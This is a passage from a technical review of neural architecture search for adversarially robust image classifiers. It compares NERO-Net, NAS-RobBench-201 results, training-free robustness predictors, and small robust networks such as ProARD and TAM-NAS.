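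Defining A over correctly classified images created a loophole similar to the one in Saha and colleagues' measure. A model that gives nearly every image the same label can look highly robust on the few images it gets right. The search therefore penalises any candidate that assigns more than 90% of images to one class.

The researchers knew that FGSM overstates robustness, but they chose it because PGD reduces the accuracy of almost every network without adversarial training to about zero, which would leave the search with almost no differences in robustness to select on. The best candidate reached 87.5% clean accuracy and 33.3% adversarial accuracy. They then trained it and NSGA-Net ten times each, in separate rounds of longer ordinary training and adversarial training. The table converts their figures to robust accuracy in the usual sense, which counts images misclassified before the attack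 as failures.

| Test | NSGA-Net, ordinary training | NERO-Net, ordinary training | NSGA-Net, adversarial training | NERO-Net, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.6% | 93.5% | 84.9% | 84.1% |
| FGSM | 38.0% | 44.8% | 55.1% | 50.5% |
| 20-step PGD | 0.0% | 0.1% | 43.1% | 37.6% |
| AutoAttack | – | – | 40.0% | 34.0% |
| AutoAttack, limited total change | – | – | 51.6% | 59.7% |

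After ordinary training, the evolved network led by almost seven points under FGSM, the attack used in the search. Under PGD, a stronger attack, it led by only a tenth of a point.

After adversarial training, the evolved network, NERO-Net, did six points worse than NSGA-Net, the network it evolved from. The abstract gives NERO-Net's accuracy under AutoAttack as 40%, but that figure excludes images it already misclassified without an attack. The researchers used the same training settings for both networks and suggest that these settings suit smaller models. This is plausible, since NERO-Net has 26.7 million weights and NSGA-Net has 3.4 million, but they haven't yet tested it. Even if they are right, the search did poorly, because it produced a network eight times as large that needs different training settings to catch up.

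The last row is more favourable to NERO-Net, which led by eight points against attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the whole change to 0.5 instead of limiting the change to each pixel. Neither the search nor the adversarial training used such attacks. However, this test included only the two gradient-based PGD attacks from AutoAttack, so it is less able to detect gradient masking than the full version.

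### The price of a realistic score

NERO-Net's runs evaluated 2,000 candidates in total. Training them for 10 to 30 minutes each takes about 14 to 42 days of computing. Seven-step adversarial training would take roughly eight times as long, or 111 to 333 days, and the candidates would still be undertrained. Those that reached the time limit averaged about 50 epochs, while the final adversarial training lasted 200.

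Searches therefore score candidates before adversarial training, or after very little of it, which can lead them to reject the better design. In the AdvRush experiments, Mok and colleagues tested seven networks. After ordinary training, RobNet-free had the lowest accuracy under FGSM, at 37.0%, while ResNet-18 had 50.7%. After adversarial training, RobNet-free was 5.3 points ahead of ResNet-18 under AutoAttack.

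In another of their comparisons, the early score was useful for identifying the weakest designs but was a poor guide to the rest. The four designs with the lowest FGSM accuracy, at 21% to 29%, were also the four least robust after adversarial training. Among the others, one design scored 52.2% before adversarial training and another 47.5%, but afterwards the first had 48.4% accuracy under PGD and the second 52.7%.

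Adversarial training changes the weights so much that a design's behaviour beforehand may not be a good predictor of how well it can learn from attacks. NERO-Net's large network may be an example, since it withstood FGSM better without adversarial training but gained less from it. A score based on adversarially trained weights, as in ARNAS, is closer to the final goal, although it still comes from a mixture of operations rather than the finished network.

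Some recent methods skip training altogether. *Zero-cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Feng, Ou and colleagues, 2025) calculates an upper bound on the adversarial loss from a network's initial weights. *TRNAS* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes another training-free score. Such scores make it possible to compare thousands of designs with little compute, but they have to predict the effect of adversarial training from an untrained network.

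## Does searching for robustness beat searching for accuracy?

AdvRush and NERO-Net adversarially trained only a few designs each, so their results can't show whether a search for clean accuracy would have found an equally robust network. In *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) answered this question for one small search space by adversarially training every design in it. They published the results as a benchmark, NAS-RobBench-201, so other researchers can test a search method by looking up each design's accuracy instead of training it.

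In this search space, searching for accuracy finds networks almost as robust as searching for robustness does. The best search guided by PGD found networks only 0.3 percentage points more robust than those found by the same search guided by clean accuracy.

### Training all 6,466 designs

Every network in the space repeats one cell inside a fixed outer structure. The cell has four nodes and six edges, one between each pair of nodes. Each edge carries a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, average pooling, an identity link or nothing. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 designs, but many compute the same thing. For example, if every edge leaving a node carries nothing, the operations on the edges entering it don't affect the output. Without duplicates, 6,466 designs remain.

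Wu and colleagues trained each design on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of photographs in 120 classes, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. They trained it three times on each dataset, from different random starting points, for 50 epochs with seven-step PGD at 8/255. The roughly 58,000 runs took about 107,000 GPU hours, or 12 years on a single GPU. They attacked every trained network with FGSM and 20-step PGD at 3/255 and 8/255, and with AutoAttack at 8/255.

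### Two nearly identical rankings

To compare rankings, the researchers used Spearman's correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where *n* is the number of designs and *dᵢ* is the difference between design *i*'s positions in the two rankings. It is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table compares several rankings on CIFAR-10 with the one that matters most, accuracy under PGD after adversarial training. All attacks have a budget of 8/255. The last column uses the formula to convert each correlation into a typical (root-mean-square) difference in position. For unrelated rankings, it would be about 2,640 places.

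| Ranking by | Correlation | Typical difference |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM accuracy, adversarial training | 0.998 | 120 places |
| Clean accuracy, adversarial training | 0.985 | 320 places |
| Clean accuracy, ordinary training | 0.970 | 460 places |
| FGSM accuracy, ordinary training | 0.937 | 660 places |
| PGD accuracy, ordinary training | 0.382 | 2,080 places |

A correlation of 0.985 is high enough to separate good designs from bad ones, but with a typical difference of 320 places, the rankings could still disagree about the best 100. Wu and colleagues found that the clean and robust rankings agreed closely among the weaker designs and less closely near the top.

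The third row may be the most useful in practice. It suggests that an engineer could give the candidates ordinary training, which takes about an eighth of the compute of adversarial training, rank them by clean accuracy, and adversarially train only the finalists. NERO-Net's search added accuracy under FGSM after ordinary training to its score, but that measure was a worse guide than clean accuracy alone.

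### What a search for robustness gains

Wu and colleagues tried three search strategies, each with 150 lookups, or about 2% of the search space. Random search keeps the best of 150 random designs. Regularised evolution is an evolutionary search that discards the oldest designs instead of the worst. Local search tests designs that differ slightly from the current one and moves to one that performs better. The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, averaged over 100 searches.

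| Strategy | Guided by clean accuracy: clean / PGD | Guided by PGD accuracy: clean / PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 77.9% / 47.0% | 77.1% / 47.1% |
| Regularised evolution | 79.1% / 47.6% | 78.9% / 47.8% |
| Local search | 79.6% / 47.8% | 79.4% / 48.1% |

The most robust design in the space has 79.4% clean accuracy and 48.2% accuracy under PGD. Local search guided by clean accuracy came within half a point of that robust accuracy. Guiding the searches by PGD accuracy instead of clean accuracy raised robust accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8 points. Replacing random search with local search raised robust accuracy more, by 0.8 to 1.0 points. Guiding the searches by FGSM gave the same accuracy under PGD as guiding them by PGD, so FGSM, which takes less compute, is good enough once the candidates have had adversarial training.

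A gain of 0.3 points is 30 more images out of 10,000, and some of it may be luck. A search guided by PGD accuracy favours designs whose training runs went well by chance, and the final comparison probably used the same runs. When Yang and colleagues rechecked the benchmark, they got 79.6% and 48.1% for the best design and attributed the difference to random seeds. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that an improvement of 1 to 2 points under AutoAttack was enough to justify proposing a new defence.

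Other choices affect robustness far more than the wiring of this cell. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a much larger CIFAR-10 network with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best design here scores 27 points lower, even though it was tested with PGD, a weaker attack.

The clean-guided searches in the table looked up the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks, so they saved no training. Wu and colleagues did not run a search guided by clean accuracy after ordinary training. The correlation of 0.970 suggests that such a search would do nearly as well, but running one would be a better test.

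### Why ordinary training gave a different answer

*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) had already reported attacks on the same 6,466 designs after ordinary training. In its data, the correlation between the rankings by clean accuracy and by accuracy under PGD at 8/255 is only 0.322. On its own, this correlation would suggest that accuracy and robustness are largely separate goals.

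The low correlation probably comes from the strength of the attack. Without adversarial training, almost every network's accuracy falls to near zero under PGD at this budget, and Feng and colleagues call such data "not informative". If a network classifies about 10 of 10,000 altered images correctly, chance typically moves that count by about three, so a small gap between two networks is weak evidence of a real difference.

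When accuracies under attack are near zero, ranking networks by them can also favor a useless network. A network that gives every image the same label keeps 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under any attack, so it ranks above an accurate network that PGD reduces to 0%. The search space contains at least one such design, the cell with nothing on any edge.

The rest of the data supports this explanation. FGSM leaves the networks with more accuracy to compare, and accuracy under FGSM has a correlation of 0.891 with clean accuracy. Feng and colleagues also tested their own robustness score on these networks. At a tiny budget of 0.1/255, it predicted accuracy under four attacks equally well. At larger budgets, its correlation with accuracy rose under FGSM but disappeared under Square Attack and self-adjusting PGD.

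Searching for robustness may still help a developer who will not use adversarial training. At a budget of 1/255, Jung and colleagues found that a search guided by accuracy under FGSM attack produced more robust networks than one guided by clean accuracy. But this protects only against changes of a single brightness level. Anyone studying the effect of the design also has reason to avoid adversarial training, as *NERO-Net* did in its search. But a developer who needs to withstand changes of 8/255 has to use adversarial training, and so needs to know which designs benefit most from it.

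### Predicting robustness from an untrained network

Lookups require no new training only because Wu and colleagues have already trained the networks. Their figures imply an average of 1.8 GPU hours per run, so training 150 new candidates would take about 280 GPU hours even with one run each. Training-free predictors, also called zero-cost proxies, instead score a network in seconds from its random initial weights.

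Many of them use the neural tangent kernel, a table that shows how learning from one image affects the network's output for another. For images xᵢ and xⱼ, the entry is

$$K_{ij} = \big\langle \nabla_\theta f(x_i),\, \nabla_\theta f(x_j) \big\rangle,$$

where ∇θf(x) lists how fast the output *f* changes with each weight. The angle brackets mean that we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. If the entry is large, a training step that raises the output for one image also raises it for the other. This makes it hard to learn different labels for the two.

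Suppose a network has two weights, and its gradients for two images are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each image depends on its own weight, so training can fit them independently. If the gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), almost every step moves both outputs together. The two kernels are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

The smallest eigenvalue of a kernel determines how fast training fits the hardest pattern of labels. It is 1 for the first kernel and about 0.005 for the second, so the second network would take about 200 times as long to learn opposite labels for the two images. In theory, the kernel of an extremely wide network stays constant during training, so researchers can measure it before training starts. The kernel of a real network changes, so the prediction is only approximate.

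Wu and colleagues extended this theory to adversarial training by proving a limit on the error under attack that depends on kernels computed from adversarial examples. When training uses only adversarial examples, the relevant kernel is computed from images attacked twice, with the second attack starting from the result of the first. On their benchmark, kernels from attacked images predicted accuracy better than the ordinary kernel, and FGSM examples generally worked better than PGD examples.

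However, these results don't confirm the theory, because the researchers saved time by scoring networks with the kernel's Frobenius norm instead of its smallest eigenvalue. In the example above, the norm is 1.41 for the first kernel and 2.0 for the second, so it ranks the two networks in the wrong order. Feng and colleagues replace the eigenvalue with the average of the kernel's entries, which is 0.5 for the first kernel and 1.0 for the second, so it also ranks the networks in the wrong order.

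### How well the predictors choose

The next table shows what several methods found on the benchmark for CIFAR-10. KNAS, EigenNAS and NASI use the tangent kernel or quantities derived from it. NASWOT measures how differently the neurons respond to different images, and CRoZe checks whether an untrained network responds similarly to clean and altered images. The last three rows come from tests by Yang and colleagues, who developed TRNAS.

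| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| KNAS, with PGD examples | 76.7% | 47.2% |
| EigenNAS | 76.6% | 47.1% |
| NASWOT | 76.6% | 47.1% |
| NASI | 66.6% | 37.9% |
| CRoZe | 77.2% | 42.7% |
| Feng and colleagues | 77.9% | 47.0% |
| TRNAS | 79.6% | 48.1% |

Most of these methods did about as well as random search with 150 adversarially trained networks. That is a good result for methods that train no networks, though a short local search still finds better designs. The figure for CRoZe may be a misprint. Its network had 51.4% accuracy under FGSM, and other networks with similar FGSM accuracy had about 47% under PGD.

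By contrast, two methods that do train a supernet performed badly. DARTS found a network with 21.3% accuracy under PGD, and AdvRush found one with 33.0%. DARTS tends to choose too many identity links, which would explain its network's clean accuracy of only 33.2%. AdvRush's robustness term raised accuracy under PGD by almost 12 points over DARTS, but it could not make up for a search strategy that works poorly in this space.

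TRNAS found a design that matched the best one in the benchmark. Yang and colleagues score each untrained network on its pattern of activations and how consistent its features are. They acknowledge that the score favours convolutions over pooling, which increases the number of weights. That preference helps in this space, where the ten most robust designs have 3×3 convolutions on most edges. To show that TRNAS measures more than size, they would need to compare it with a count of convolutions.

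Its advantage was smaller in the much larger DARTS search space. Its networks averaged 52.96% accuracy under PGD over 20 searches, with a standard deviation of 0.38 points, compared with the best published results of 52.75% for Feng and colleagues and 52.63% for CRoZe.

Feng and colleagues tested how well predictors ranked 223 adversarially trained designs from the DARTS space by robust accuracy. Their own score, which multiplies a term based on the tangent kernel by the curvature measure from AdvRush, did best. Its Kendall's tau was 0.33, so it put about two-thirds of pairs in the right order, compared with half by chance. A kernel-based predictor designed for clean accuracy had a tau of −0.29, so the reverse of its ranking would have matched robust accuracy nearly as well as their score did.

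Even a weak predictor can be useful if it is fast enough to score many designs. Feng and colleagues scored 1,000 random designs in about 25 minutes and adversarially trained only the highest-scoring one, which kept 49.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as AdvRush's network. But on Tiny-ImageNet, the same design kept only 15.7% under PGD, compared with 22.7% for P-DARTS. Most of the 100 highest-scoring designs had no identity links, which the researchers consider a likely error because networks without them are hard to train.

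Newer work also finds that these predictors are reliable only in some settings. *InTrain* (2026), which proposes another predictor of clean accuracy, notes that many existing ones correlate inconsistently with accuracy across datasets and search spaces. *LLM-Guided Neural Architecture Search for Robust Co-Design of Physical Neural Networks* (2026) tested 13 such predictors on 200 designs from the same search space as NAS-RobBench-201. Under severe simulated faults in optical hardware, nearly all the correlations with accuracy were negative. Hardware faults are not adversarial attacks, but the result is a reason to check a predictor before reusing it under new conditions.

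### How far the result reaches

Size probably explains much of the agreement between clean and robust accuracy. A 3×3 convolution has nine times as many weights as a 1×1 convolution with the same number of channels, and the other three operations have none. The designs therefore range from cells with hardly any weights to cells with convolutions on every edge. Extra capacity tends to improve both kinds of accuracy, and very small networks do badly on both.

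The effect of empty edges is consistent with this. The table gives the results for the most robust design with each number of them.

| Edges that carry nothing | Clean accuracy | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.5% | 48.3% |
| 1 | 79.3% | 48.0% |
| 2 | 78.4% | 47.1% |
| 3 | 74.6% | 44.4% |
| 4 | 53.2% | 31.9% |

Robustness depends on more than size, at least without adversarial training. Jung and colleagues found that accuracy under attack ranged from about 20% to 41% among networks of equal size. Repeating the comparison of rankings among equally large designs in NAS-RobBench-201 would show whether clean accuracy still predicts robustness independently of size. Wu and colleagues do not report this test, although their published data would allow it.

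Clean accuracy seems to be a weaker guide to robustness when all the candidates are reasonably good. Feng and colleagues list clean accuracy and AutoAttack results for nine adversarially trained networks, including ResNet-18, P-DARTS and RobNet-free. Eight of the nine have clean accuracies within about two points of each other. The Spearman correlation between clean accuracy and AutoAttack results is only 0.47. Nine networks are too few for a precise estimate, but the figure is far below 0.985. An engineer choosing among strong designs therefore still has reason to measure their robustness directly.

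The benchmark also fixes much of what an engineer could change. All its networks are convolutional, so it provides no evidence about transformers. The cell options don't include separable or dilated convolutions. The outer structure is also fixed, so a search cannot test whether a shorter or narrower last stage helps, as Huang and colleagues found it does for Wide ResNets.

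## Searching for networks that are small and robust

Saha and colleagues designed a Bayesian search for networks that run on microcontrollers, scoring candidates on both memory use and resistance to attack. Few searches consider both efficiency and robustness. *HERCULES*, a 2026 survey by Gambella and colleagues, lists 33 methods that search for efficient networks and six that search for networks robust to adversarial examples, but only three that search for both. One of the three, NADAR, adds layers to an existing network, producing one with 50.6 million weights. Another, ANAS, chooses how many filters to keep in each layer. Only the third, RoHNAS, scores designs by their energy use, latency and memory on a specialised chip, and its search took about 2,000 GPU hours.

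The list omits TAM-NAS, RoCo-NAS, RC-NAS, ProARD and LRNAS (2024), a gradient-based search for lightweight robust networks. But eight methods are still few compared with 33.

ProARD can save a lot of compute when an engineer needs networks for many different devices. But the papers on ProARD and the three earlier methods don't reliably show that the searched networks are more robust than hand-designed or pruned networks of the same size with the same adversarial training.

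### Why a weighted sum can miss the right size

Weighted sums can miss a good compromise between size and robust accuracy, just as they can between clean and robust accuracy. Suppose a search chooses among four hypothetical networks by scoring each on its robust accuracy minus μ points per million weights.

| Invented network | Weights (millions) | Robust accuracy | Score, μ = 2 | Score, μ = 3.25 | Score, μ = 4 |
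|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 40% | 38 | 36.75 | **36** |
| Q | 2 | 43% | 39 | 36.5 | 35 |
| R | 4 | 50% | **42** | **37** | 34 |
| S | 3 | 42% | 36 | 32.25 | 30 |

Q does not win at any value of μ, because it beats P only when μ is below 3 and beats R only when μ is above 3.5. Yet Q is the best choice for a device that can hold 2 million weights.

TAM-NAS, RoCo-NAS and ProARD avoid this problem with NSGA-II, an evolutionary method that needs no μ. It sorts the candidates into fronts. P, Q and R form the first, which is the Pareto front. S is in the second, because Q is both smaller and more robust. NSGA-II fills the next generation starting with the first front. If only part of a front fits, it keeps networks with few close neighbours, so that the selected networks cover a wide range of sizes.

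A search that maximised robust accuracy under a hard limit of 2 million weights would also find Q. ProARD combines the two approaches, using NSGA-II to balance clean and robust accuracy under a limit on arithmetic operations.

### Robust distillation

Mądry et al. and Ye et al. found that small networks often learn little from adversarial training on their own. In robust distillation, a small student network learns from a large teacher network already trained adversarially.

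ProARD uses a version called RSLAD. For each image *x*, the teacher outputs a probability for every class, T(x). An attack then looks for the change δ that moves the student's probabilities, S(x + δ), as far as possible from T(x). Training adjusts the student to reduce

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x),T(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x+\delta),T(x)\big),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and α sets the importance of the altered image. The correct label does not appear in the formula. The student learns to give the teacher's answer for the clean image whether or not someone has altered the image.

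For example, suppose the teacher rates an image 70% cat, 25% fox and 5% car. The student gives 65%, 30% and 5% for the clean image, but 40%, 50% and 10% for the altered one. The student's divergence from the teacher is below 0.01 on the clean image and about 0.2 on the altered one, so with α = 0.5 nearly all the loss comes from the altered image.

### ProARD: one network that contains many

Ordinary robust distillation produces one student per run, so an engineer with 50 kinds of device would need 50 runs. *ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025) instead trains one adjustable network, and the engineer can extract students of suitable sizes from it without retraining them.

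They built two such networks, one based on ResNet and one on MobileNet, a family designed for phones. The ResNet version has three adjustable properties: width (the number of channels that each block outputs), depth (the number of blocks in each stage) and expansion (the number of channels inside each block). The MobileNet version varies the size of the filters instead of the width. With five stages, two to four blocks per stage, and three choices each of width and expansion for every block, the number of possible students is

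$$\big(9^2 + 9^3 + 9^4\big)^5 \approx 2\times 10^{19}.$$

The training order matters:

1. Train the largest version with TRADES for 300 epochs. This becomes the teacher.
2. For 120 epochs, sample students that differ only in width (or filter size) and train them by robust distillation.
3. For another 120 epochs, vary depth as well.
4. For a final 120 epochs, vary expansion too.

The students use parts of the teacher's own weights, so training a student also changes the teacher and every other student that shares those weights.

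Mousavi and colleagues also tried varying all three properties at random from the start, again with a trained teacher. This worked much worse than the progressive order. For the ResNet version, the progressive order improved the clean accuracy of the most accurate student by 13% and the robust accuracy of the most robust one by 14%. For the MobileNet version, it improved them by 10% and 5%. This is probably because very different students push the shared weights toward different values, while the progressive order lets the larger students settle before the smaller ones start to interfere.

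Attacking every candidate during the search would take too long, so the researchers trained a small fully connected network to predict a student's clean accuracy and its accuracy under 20-step PGD from the student's settings. They trained it on measurements from 2,000 sampled students. On 300 other students, its typical error was about 0.7 percentage points for each accuracy. NSGA-II then ran for 100 generations using only these predictions.

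The table compares the selected students with fixed designs trained either with TRADES or by robust distillation from a large Wide ResNet. The PGD attack used 20 steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The weight counts are for the CIFAR-10 networks, and the CIFAR-100 networks are slightly larger.

| Design and training | Weights (millions) | CIFAR-10, clean / PGD | CIFAR-100, clean / PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
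| MobileNetV3, TRADES | 4.2 | 80.0% / 48.6% | 53.4% / 27.2% |
| MobileNetV3, distilled | 4.2 | 81.2% / 50.5% | 54.9% / 28.7% |
| MobileNet student, ProARD | 5.3 | 80.6% / 50.9% | 55.3% / 27.8% |
| ResNet-50, TRADES | 23.5 | 84.7% / 52.6% | 54.6% / 25.8% |
| ResNet-50, distilled | 23.5 | 86.0% / 52.6% | 55.3% / 26.5% |
| ResNet student, ProARD | 24.9 | 87.0% / 54.2% | 60.1% / 25.9% |

Distillation helped the smaller design, MobileNetV3, more than it helped ResNet-50. It raised MobileNetV3's robust accuracy by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on CIFAR-100, while ResNet-50 gained nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 points on CIFAR-100.

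Compared with ordinary distillation, ProARD's students were 0.4 and 1.6 points more robust on CIFAR-10 but 0.9 and 0.6 points less robust on CIFAR-100. They were also larger. The MobileNet student has a quarter more weights than MobileNetV3, because the search limited arithmetic but not storage. Even with 8-bit weights, it would take up 5.3 MB, about five times the storage of a typical microcontroller. ProARD's main achievement is therefore to roughly match ordinary distillation without a separate training run for each device.

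Mousavi and colleagues report that for 50 devices ProARD needs a sixtieth of the GPU hours that separate distillation would take. The saving depends on the number of devices, because ProARD runs its 660 epochs of training only once. But a 60-fold saving over 50 devices implies that all of ProARD's training takes less compute than one separate run. This is possible if each separate run also trains its own Wide ResNet teacher. Since one teacher can serve all 50 students, a fairer comparison would probably show a smaller, though still large, saving.

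### Three earlier searches

*Tiny Adversarial Multi-Objective Oneshot Neural Architecture Search* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes TAM-NAS, which minimises clean error, error under PGD and the number of weights. Its search space starts from ShuffleNetV2, a hand-designed network for phones. Each layer can use one of 22 blocks and one of ten widths. Some blocks compare each part of the image with every other part, and Xie and colleagues expected this to filter out an attacker's changes.

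Candidates inherit their weights from a supernet. The supernet's adversarial training confines most of each attack's computation to the first layer, which cuts an epoch to 2.5 minutes on one GPU, or about 42 hours for all 1,000 epochs. But the training switches to a new design only every 20 epochs, so it covers just 50 designs. That may be why fine-tuning the inherited weights gave worse results than training the selected networks from scratch.

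One selected network has 1.68 million weights and kept 31.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. In the ten best networks, the image-comparing blocks and wide layers tended to come early, and simpler, narrower layers late. The researchers then built a network from these networks' most common choice at each layer. It has 2.15 million weights and kept 35.0% accuracy, compared with 31.7% for a searched network of almost the same size. Huang, Wang and colleagues also found that narrow late layers help.

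In *RoCo-NAS*, Geraeinejad, Sinaei and colleagues counted arithmetic operations instead of weights and used no adversarial training. Their evolutionary search ran for 20 generations with a population of 40. To measure robustness quickly, they tested every candidate on the same 9,791 adversarial images, which they had generated in advance using four standard networks. This measures resistance to transfer attacks from those four networks, so the search may favour designs that make different mistakes from them but are just as easy to attack directly.

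RoCo-NAS generally produced larger networks than a version of the search without the robustness goal, up to eight times as large. Geraeinejad and colleagues therefore compared one network from each search that used about the same amount of arithmetic. The RoCo-NAS network, with 3.13 million weights, kept 56.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 51.0% for the other, with 3.27 million. They don't state the perturbation budget, but it was probably far below 8/255, because the networks did this well without adversarial training. The result suggests that the robustness goal changed more than the networks' size, but it comes from a single pair.

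Wang, Sapkota and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness*, start from a large Wide ResNet and let a reinforcement-learning agent shrink it. The agent receives a description of the large network, its computing cost, and a measure of how strongly the chosen attack changes its outputs. For each of the three stages, it decides how much depth and width to keep and which type of block to use. Its reward, if the smaller network stays within the computing budget, is

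$$r = C(2-C)\cdot\frac{A_{small}}{A_{large}},$$

where each *A* is a robust accuracy and *C* measures compression, apparently the share of the large network that the agent removes. Removing half of it with no loss of robust accuracy earns 0.75. Removing three-quarters and keeping 90% of the robust accuracy earns 0.84, so the agent prefers the smaller network.

The agent first trains on a mixture of datasets, attacks and starting networks for about 45 hours, then adapts to a particular task in 3 to 10 hours. During the initial training it tries 500 networks, training each for five epochs and scoring it on only 256 images, so a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points. The initial training still seems to help, since accuracy under AutoAttack on Tiny-ImageNet was 28.6% with it and 25.9% without.

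On CIFAR-10, the agent found a network with 18.8 million weights, about half the size of the starting network. Wang and colleagues report that it kept 57.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, but it is still far too large for a microcontroller.

### Equal size and equal training

To show that a search finds better small networks, researchers would have to compare the network it finds with others of the same size, using the same adversarial training and the same reliable attack. The table shows how closely each method's evaluation on CIFAR-10 meets these conditions.

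| Method | Searched network | Closest rival | Same adversarial training? | Pruned rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAM-NAS | 2.15 million weights, 35.0% under PGD | MobileNetV3, 4.93 million, 26.7% | Unclear | No |
| RoCo-NAS | 3.13 million, 56.6% under PGD | Searched without robustness goal, 3.27 million, 51.0% | Neither had any | No |
| RC-NAS | 18.8 million, 57.7% under AutoAttack | Hand-designed ResNet, 19.2 million, 54.4% | Yes, TRADES | Yes, on Tiny-ImageNet |
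| ProARD | 5.3 million, 50.9% under PGD | MobileNetV3, 4.2 million, 50.5% | Both distilled, with different teachers | No |

The MobileNetV3 in the first row looks poorly trained. It kept 26.7% accuracy under attack in the TAM-NAS comparison, but 48.6% in the ProARD experiments, which used the same kind of attack and a version with fewer weights. ResNet-18 was also 10.6 points more robust than Xie and colleagues' network in their own results, with five times as many weights, yet they write that their network outperforms it.

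RC-NAS is compared with the best-matched rival, the network that Huang, Lu and colleagues designed by hand, but the attack is a problem. Wang and colleagues write that they built the adversarial examples on the large starting network, which makes them transfer attacks rather than attacks built on the network being tested. The results are consistent with this. Accuracy under PGD fell only from 61.1% at a budget of 4/255 to 60.2% at 16/255, although quadrupling the budget should do far more damage. On Tiny-ImageNet, the network also scored higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, although AutoAttack is stronger and should give the lower score.

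The hand-designed network's 54.4% is the same figure Huang, Lu and colleagues published in 2022, presumably for direct attacks. If the searched network was tested only on transferred examples, its 3.2-point lead may be due to an easier test.

The same problem affects the only comparison with pruning. On Tiny-ImageNet, with the same computing budget, RC-NAS had 28.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 17.9% for HYDRA and 17.1% for HARP. The networks compared with RC-NAS may also have had worse training, since the large network trained with TRADES had a clean accuracy of 36.0% here, while what appears to be the same network with the same training reached 41.2% elsewhere in the paper.

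Other experiments suggest that simpler methods are hard to beat. In *Analysing robustness of tiny deep neural networks* (2023), Mousavi, Zoljodi and Daneshtalab took MobileNet-tiny, a small network from an earlier architecture search, and widened it by hand. They trained each version with TRADES and attacked it directly with 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Version of MobileNet-tiny | Weights (millions) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
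|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 69.2% | 39.9% |
| More channels inside each block | 0.52 | 76.0% | 46.8% |
| More output channels | 1.09 | 78.2% | 48.0% |
| Still more output channels | 2.28 | 79.2% | 47.1% |

Changing one setting added 120,000 weights and almost seven points of robust accuracy. The widened network is a quarter the size of the best one from TAM-NAS and 11.8 points more robust, though the training differed. ProARD's MobileNet student is only 4.1 points more robust than the widened network and has ten times as many weights. With 8-bit weights, the widened network would take up about 0.5 MB, which fits in a typical microcontroller's storage. TAM-NAS and ProARD would both need to outperform such a network under the same training to show that their searches are worthwhile for very small devices.

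Pruned networks are even harder to beat on storage. In the *Adversarial Pruning* benchmark, a ResNet-18 that HARP pruned to 99% sparsity kept 45.5% accuracy under AutoAttack with about 112,000 nonzero weights. Storing each weight and its position in a total of three bytes would take about 340 kB. However, this pruning is unstructured, so the network would run no faster on an ordinary chip. Engineers who are short of storage therefore have good reason to try pruning first, but those who need speed on ordinary hardware have more to gain from a search.
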